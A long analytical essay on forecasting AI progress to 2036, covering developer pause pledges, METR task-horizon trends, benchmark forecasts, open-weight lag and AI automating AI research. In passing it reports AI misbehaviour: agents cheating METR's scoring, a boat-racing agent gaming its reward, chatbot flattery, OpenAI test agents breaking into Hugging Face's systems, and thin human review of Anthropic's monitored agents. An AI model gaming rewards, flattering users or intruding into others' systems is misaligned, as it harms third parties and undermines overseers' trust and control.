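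In February, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. Nine months later, it made a fresh decision to hold back a model because the model's safeguards weren't good enough, which is close to what the old pledge had described. Someone who concluded in March that Anthropic would no longer slow down would have been wrong, as would someone who relied on its position in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said that month its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

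Anthropic's behaviour looks more consistent if, as another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests, the company wants every leading developer to slow down but won't stop alone. On this account, by November OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems and Chinese companies seemed to be falling further behind, so Anthropic lost less ground by delaying than it would have in February. If this is right, Anthropic's underlying aim hardly changed in 2026 while its rivals' situation shifted. Forecasters would then do better to rely on the conditions a company attaches to its plans than on any particular promise. However, the explanation is one outsider's guess, made after the event.

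### A later date or a different path?

So far the pauses have mostly just delayed releases. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed work on Astra, it said it would eventually release the model. It did so within a month. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. It is also the first public OpenAI model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI's customers therefore got a stronger Astra only a month or two later than planned.

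A single delay matters very little over ten years. If the task horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes the horizon on any given date about 21% shorter, but each level arrives only six weeks late. The delay matters more for who is ahead in 2026. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and that Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

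A delay that recurs with every model can change the growth rate. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule of this kind. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

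Suppose, as an extreme case, that each doubling of the task horizon needs one new model, that this takes four months, and that work towards the next doubling stops completely during the wait:

| Wait after each model | Time per doubling | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 30 |
| 14 days | About 4.5 months | About 27 |
| 60 days | About 6 months | About 20 |
| 90 days | About 7 months | About 17 |

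With a 60-day wait, the horizon after ten years would be about a thousand times shorter than with no wait. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models and safety research would be exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Even so, a modest rule applied to every model could affect AI in 2036 far more than a single dramatic pause.

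The pauses have also changed how OpenAI trains its models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate. The restriction may affect what the models are good at, though nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how. OpenAI can also lift the restriction at any time.

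Amodei says only a law can make all developers follow such rules. He has a commercial reason to want his rivals slowed too, but the record of voluntary limits supports his claim. If Anthropic's 14-day rule is still in force after its first month, its chance of lasting another year will be only about 8% under the persistence rule. A law should have a better chance of lasting, because Anthropic couldn't repeal it alone. But Congress had not passed one as of early December 2026, so a forecast that mandatory waits will slow AI by 2036 depends mainly on what legislators will do.

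## How well capability trends have predicted AI progress

Capability trends don't depend on any one company keeping its word. Forecasters can check them, like targets, by comparing what they implied with what happened. The best-known AI trend is METR's series of task horizons. So far, people who extended it have mostly expected slower progress than METR later measured.

### How METR computes a task horizon

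METR works in four steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful human time, a researcher estimates one. The current set has about 230 tasks.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
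4. It plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential, which gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the time a human needs, and $\beta$ a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

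$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully.

### Testing the 2025 fit

In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 24 February, had a horizon of 60 minutes according to the revised figures that METR (2026) published the following January. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Sonnet. For that date the fit implied

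$$60\times 2^{346/207}\approx 191\text{ minutes}$$

or about 3.2 hours. In March METR (2026) put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times as long. The 2025 fit would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so it was thirteen months late on a forecast made less than a year ahead.

The 12-hour figure reflects a correction from 3 March 2026, when METR removed a penalty in its software that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

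Measurement error could explain some of the miss but probably not all of it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the predicted 3.2 hours. Sonnet's horizon was also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes would have given a forecast of 5.6 hours, just inside the range for Opus.

The choice of starting date matters a great deal. METR's January update also gives doubling times for more recent models only:

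| Models included | Doubling time | Implied horizon in February 2026 | When 12 hours would grow to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.2 hours | April 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.3 hours | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours | November 2027 |

The fit to models since 2024 comes closest to the outcome, but the comparison favors it because METR calculated it in January 2026 from models released through November 2025. The data therefore already included most of the growth being predicted. A fairer test starts from the last of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Ten weeks of growth at a doubling time of 89 days gives 9.4 hours, about a fifth below the measured value and well within the measurement error.

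In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether to fit the trend to a long record or a short, recent one. METR had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only a handful of models supported this. A long record is less sensitive to one unusual model, while a short one responds sooner when the pace changes. The two fits give dates two and a half years apart for when a model will handle a task that takes a person a working year.

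Ajeya Cotra, an experienced forecaster who has since joined METR, made the same kind of error in 2026. On 14 January she predicted what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because recent growth looked faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By 5 March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she considered her forecast much too conservative. In May, METR measured at least 16 hours for another Claude model, so the year's best horizon had passed her 20th percentile with more than seven months to go.

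### How firm the measurements are

Surprisingly, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Failures on longer tasks had the opposite effect on Sonnet, lowering its horizon to 60 minutes. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the model succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but at none lasting two to four.

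METR also has few long tasks. In the January update, 31 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. The times for the other 26 are estimates, which can be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that for one task its author wrote, METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

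Errors of this kind affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. Systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had better people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

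A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult tasks of each length are for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with each further doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best horizon passed through this easier range, which may partly explain why growth since 2024 looks so fast, but horizons also kept growing quickly after they had passed 30 minutes.

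Results also depend on how METR counts cheating. AI agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and language models, then has several people review them and rescore some. As an invented example, suppose a model passes half of its 12-hour tasks but cheated on a fifth of those it passed. Not counting the cheats, its success rate is 40%. If its success rate declined with task length as gradually as that of Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 6. That is a difference of roughly one doubling, so a disagreement about which runs to disqualify could shift the estimate by several months of progress.

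### Tests that run out, and an index that doesn't

Most benchmarks can't support a long trend because they have a maximum score. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so a ten-year forecast would span about five of them. Scores near the ceiling are also hard to forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the best model scored about 72% at the end of 2024. Forecasters who expected the usual rapid rise predicted that the best score would be 88% a year later, but it was 81%.

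The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. It can then add harder tests as older ones stop distinguishing between models.

The index has grown more steadily than METR's series. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, about as fast as in METR's fit since 2023.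 The agreement isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from METR's own measurements.

Steady growth among public models can hide faster growth inside a company. From August to October 2026, METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend for a year would have predicted only about half of the gain.

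METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check this well. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth look like acceleration. Naam also points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

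### Forecasts with grades

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking people to forecast the next year. It received 421 responses, and Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; the human reference is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
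| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

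The median forecasts were very close for two of the five benchmarks and too low for two others. This is a good record for one year, but it can't be credited to trend extrapolation alone, because respondents chose their own methods and only some explained them.

Forecasters' explanations suggest that ignoring the trend made their Cybench predictions less accurate. Many who gave explanations argued that the tasks were hard without extrapolating from past growth, and some thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. On RE-Bench, forecasters whose answers fell within a range around the correct one relied somewhat more on earlier rates of improvement than those who guessed higher or lower.

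Revenue grew almost fivefold, faster than the past trend implied. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple, as it had before. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

These forecasters underestimated hacking scores and revenue even though half of them expected machines that outperform humans at everything by 2030. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI compares this with a Forecasting Research Institute study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) also drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with biology. That panel relied on judgement rather than a fitted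 curve.

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, at least at first. This scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combined existing trends with the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 58% to 84% using other ways of averaging. The forecasters had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of their forecast, and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted.

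The grade for their task-horizon forecast depends on which version is graded. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. Readers were given the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade.

By November 2026, *AI 2027* looked better on its central question, how much AI would speed up AI research. It predicted a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because METR's covers progress from all causes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi judges that progress is several months ahead of the scenario and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a more cautious forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times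 that year. But *AI 2027*'s model also predicted an 80% task horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Naam estimates that the Epoch index implied only about nine hours on METR's scale that autumn.

Forecasters who extended past growth, such as Cotra and the survey respondents who expected revenue to triple, mostly predicted too little, while those who assumed growth would accelerate predicted too much for 2025. The graded forecasts all cover less than two years, and most concern the same burst of progress, so they are closer to a single test than to many independent ones.

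### Test scores and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can check the answers. But most jobs involve other people, knowledge of earlier work and results that a program can't score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human sample as small and biased. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day of work.

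OpenAI has published figures on real research tasks, which allow a comparison. In its November update, OpenAI estimates how often its agents completed tasks on their own in March and October 2026. METR's formula can turn those rates into horizons, if 2.8 hours stands for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
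| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough. The curve is fitted exactly to two points, which leaves no data to check it, and the 80% values are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that the Epoch index implies a horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one. He concludes from this that METR's chart is badly misleading about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities.

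He is persuasive about the level, but the table only half supports him on growth. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. A forecaster could still use that trend, with a much lower starting point, to estimate when AI will sometimes manage a half-day task. It would be a poor guide to when AI will be reliable enough to work unsupervised.

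The comparison is harsher than it should be for two reasons. First, METR's human workers were new to each task, and by one estimate an expert who knows the project could finish up to ten times faster, so an hour on METR's scale may be only a few minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time. Second, OpenAI's staff may give the models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI warns about this, and nobody outside the company can measure it.

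METR has started to test less tidy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated its measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to research depends on that kind of judgement, the coding trend may be of little use for predicting when OpenAI will have its automated researcher.

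Revenue growth is some evidence that the gains in test scores matter to the economy. Customers probably would not have increased their spending almost fivefold in a year if models had improved only on tests. Some of that spending may have been experimental, but the survey's forecasters, who predicted the benchmark scores fairly well, greatly underestimated revenue.

### Spending decisions inside the trend

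Many forecasts of AI start from the growth in computing power used for training. Sarma and colleagues count this growth among the inputs with real predictive value because it follows from the economics of hardware. It also follows from what companies decide to spend. If $S$ is spending on training and $q$ is the amount of computation a dollar buys, then total computation is $C=S\,q$, and over a year

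$$\frac{C_{t+1}}{C_t}=\frac{S_{t+1}}{S_t}\times\frac{q_{t+1}}{q_t}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and better chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. Computation then grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, or about 525 over five years. If companies hold spending constant, computation grows only about fivefold over the same period. Someone who extends the curve for $C$ is therefore also assuming that companies will keep raising their budgets.

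Changes in what companies buy also affect the trend. Some forecasters attribute part of the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which could grow quickly because it began as a small share of computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, its growth has to slow to the rate of the whole budget. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training computation and research staff to slow, and its forecasts account for this.

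The causes of the acceleration are hard to separate in the Anthropic case. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both could be right, since Anthropic also spends money on staff, experiments and running its own models.

Spending plans and capability trends are therefore not independent predictors. If investors withdraw funding, developers won't build the planned data centres and capabilities will improve more slowly than the trend predicts, so both forecasts will be too high. In the formula for combining a plan with a trend, the correlation $r$ should usually be positive.

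### Tasks without a trend

Nobody can extend a trend for an ability that AI systems don't yet have. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI), considers this the main weakness of extrapolating more than a few years ahead. He agrees that past rates of progress are often the more reliable guide for tasks that AI can already do a little, but he expects most future economic gains to come from tasks it can't do at all. Erdil is also one of the three founders of Mechanize who think full automation is inevitable.

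Erdil's best evidence is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. A forecaster who extended everything in it would have predicted better versions of the 2016 systems and missed the abilities that people in 2025 thought most important. Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the tasks that language models could affect at the time and the share of them worth automating, so his figure covers cheaper and better versions of existing systems.

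Erdil would start instead from the human brain, which shows that a machine of a certain size can do these tasks. By his estimates, companies already have as much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a brain uses in learning. What they lack is an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most $10^{45}$ operations. If AI developers have used up to $10^{30}$ so far, and the total needed is equally likely to lie at any power of ten in between, then a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives

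$$\frac{3}{45-30}=20\%$$

He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

The calculation gives a number where no trend exists, but most of it is assumption. The $10^{45}$ figure for evolution is an upper limit from physics, not an estimate of what evolution needed. If the true requirement were at most $10^{36}$, the same formula would give 50%. The thousandfold increase is itself a forecast about spending.

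Developers can name an ability as a goal before anyone can measure it. OpenAI did this with AGI in its 2018 charter, when no benchmark came close to testing for it. A forecaster who took the charter seriously would have known to look beyond the abilities in Ng's table, but not which other abilities would come first or when.

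## Whether intentions tell less as AI becomes more capable

More capable AI could make a developer's aims worse evidence of how AI will develop, even if the developer never changed them. Other companies might build the same system anyway, AI might take over the research, the system might not do what its makers wanted, and the pressure to compete might become too strong to resist. Each argument has a reasonable reply, but some of the replies support relying on human intentions in general and give little reason to rely on any one developer's.

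### When others can build the same system

If several companies can build a system, one company's refusal to build it won't delay it for long. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer. The best models have been closed, so researchers measure how many months pass before an open-weight model performs as well.

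Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models using its capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Either score could be off by several points. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar comparisons for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A third analysis, *How far behind are open models*, draws on 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

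The table also includes the other estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the models did | When | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, combined in one index | To October 2025 | About 3 months |
| The same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
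| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. The figure from these benchmarks may be somewhat too high, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse.

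All of these lags measure the age of the closed models that open-weight models have just matched, not the time it will take to match today's best. When Epoch AI estimated a four-month lag, the gap on the index was 8 points. If open-weight models improve by 14 points a year, about as fast as the frontier has recently, they will need nearly seven months to gain those 8 points.

Even a ten-month lag is short for a forecast about 2036. If OpenAI refused to build something in 2030 and open-weight developers stayed equally close behind, anyone could have it in 2031. The open-weight version might also be cheaper. One of AISI's long tests cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about $46 on GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did equally well. The developer of an open-weight model also couldn't hold people to its stated purpose, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer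 can't take the copies back.

However, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. If the task horizon doubles every $D$ months, a developer that is $L$ months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

If the horizon doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's horizon. If progress sped up until the horizon doubled every month, the same lag would leave the follower with a sixteenth. So the leaders' aims could matter more as AI advances, even if the lag stayed the same.

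Scarce chips do more to determine which companies reach a level of capability first than which reach it at all, though a few companies with enough chips may keep the frontier to themselves. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on the index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

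The leading developers' intentions would predict more if the followers depend on the leaders for progress. In mid-2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity, and found it far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the gap. If followers improve mainly by copying, they will slow down when the leaders do, and the measured lag will make them look more independent than they are. Nobody can check this yet, because the leaders have never all stopped long enough to show whether the followers would slow down too.

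Which of those few companies leads also changes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely used ranking, while OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. OpenAI's decision should determine who has abilities like GPT-6 Cyber's for some months. For longer forecasts, the intentions of the leading companies as a group would be a better guide than any one company's.

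### When AI does the research

As AI carries out more of its own development, a developer's plan describes less of what happens each day. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share at AL4 was under 1% in February. By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it at AL5.

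To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic relied on its own product to grade that product. The method also misses work that leaves no written record, which may include much of the thinking about what to try next.

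People now see very little of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff look at about 50 of them.

Doing a large share of the work isn't the same as speeding it up by a large amount. Under Amdahl's law, if AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

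$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the project would be only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still take as long to do the rest. AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace this way. The real gain may be larger, since Claude also speeds up work it shares with people. But human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

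The evidence doesn't establish that AI has produced a lasting doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic was uncertain and covered progress from all causes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that people find it hard to judge accurately how much faster they work, so asking staff doesn't settle the question either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* notes that Anthropic's June report didn't separate the contribution of AI from those of computing power, data and human-led research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that report a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster, not a system improving itself. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, finds good evidence of progress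 towards full automation but says much less is understood about how far it would speed up AI progress.

People also still choose what to work on. Work at AL4 starts from a person's instruction, and Anthropic expects something similar for a while. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future in which people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is on this path.

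If that is right, executives' intentions might become *more* informative. Executives have always depended on employees who can object, and Google's 2018 pledge not to build weapons followed a protest by its staff. Agents that follow instructions won't protest, so a company with 30,000 of them may carry out its leaders' plans more faithfully than one with the same number of engineers. Forecasters can also infer some of those plans from how companies divide their computing power. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. That figure understates the effort, since safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models. Still, a forecaster will learn more about Anthropic's priorities by tracking that percentage than by reading another essay about them.

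This defence fails at AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build and release the solution itself. Developers would then have chosen the starting point but perhaps little of what followed.

### When a system does something else

Developers might also keep control of the research and still get systems that don't behave as they wanted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this argument in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He thinks AI systems are more grown than made, because developers set the initial conditions and get a system too complex for them to have designed. He also says he can see a path to systems designing their successors, and can't rule out that they will eventually have wishes of their own about the design.

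His example of unintended behaviour is from 2016, when OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game. The boat was supposed to finish the race. Instead it went round in circles where it could keep collecting points, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished.

A more serious case came ten years later, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the incident, and METR investigated it independently.

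The boat is better evidence that stated purposes predict behaviour poorly than that human aims do. OpenAI wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which it did. Someone who knew only that OpenAI wanted it to win would have predicted its behaviour badly, but someone who knew how OpenAI calculated the reward could have done much better.

Flattery by chatbots may have a similar cause. Clark describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which 11 leading models approved of what users had done 50% more often than people did. In one set of cases where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models said 51% of the time that the user wasn't at fault. Volunteers who talked to a flattering model became less willing to repair the conflict they had described, yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality. No developer lists flattery among its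 purposes, but a company that trains models on users' ratings, or wants users to come back, has a reason to produce it.

So training aims still shape behaviour, and forecasters should ask developers what they reward in training as well as what they hope for. Developers rarely publish their rewards in detail, and even a complete list might not have been enough to predict the Hugging Face incident.

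Developers also change course after things go wrong. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering what its agents had done. A company that keeps making corrections may end up with systems closer to its original purpose than the early failures suggest. But it can correct only the failures it notices, and only if they leave it able to act.

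There is one published figure on how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring software blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions in August. That is a low rate, but across more than a billion actions it comes to roughly 21,000 blocks. Some were presumably false alarms, and the figure leaves out any harmful action that the software didn't recognise. If Anthropic published the same figure for each new model, forecasters could see whether unintended actions become more common as the models improve.

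### More to gain and more to fear

A company that holds back gives up more as AI becomes more valuable. Barnett and colleagues expect efforts to hold back a technology to fail when the technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who leads.

A company's promise to pause should become less believable as AI progress speeds up, unless its rivals have to pause too. At a doubling time of four months, a six-week pause leaves the company's task horizon about a fifth shorter than it would otherwise have been. If the horizon doubled every month, the same pause would leave it about three-fifths shorter. A pause that was tolerable in 2026 could therefore be ruinous later.

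Only governments can make rivals pause, and they have more reason to do so as AI becomes more dangerous. Clark expects some kind of crisis and thinks it would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things." If he is right, the systems that put companies under the most pressure to abandon their limits could also lead governments to impose limits on everyone.

Events in 2026 support this only modestly. After Dario Amodei called in September for regulation and a broader slowdown, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace themselves. The White House did set up a framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it was voluntary and didn't cover open-weight models.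 Restraining only closed developers could even help open-weight developers catch up.

Governments may also act in ways that no developer planned for. IFP wants the United States to prepare early, partly because it fears that a political backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would disrupt both the capability trend and the companies' plans. Governments also respond to rivalry with other states, not just to danger, and that rivalry gives them a reason to want the most capable systems for themselves.

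Anthropic has proposed a verifiable international pause, which matters for a forecast of 2036 if governments take it up. Otherwise, the proposal mainly shows what Anthropic says it would accept. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician outside the company, doubts that it wants to slow down.

### Trends leave their range too

Advanced AI is a problem for forecasts based on trends as well as for the forecasts based on intentions discussed so far. A trend is most reliable within the range where people measured it, and advanced AI is outside that range by definition.

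Some measures of AI capability can no longer track further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to reaching its ceiling fifteen months later. METR's task-horizon measurements have a similar problem with tasks longer than about 16 hours.

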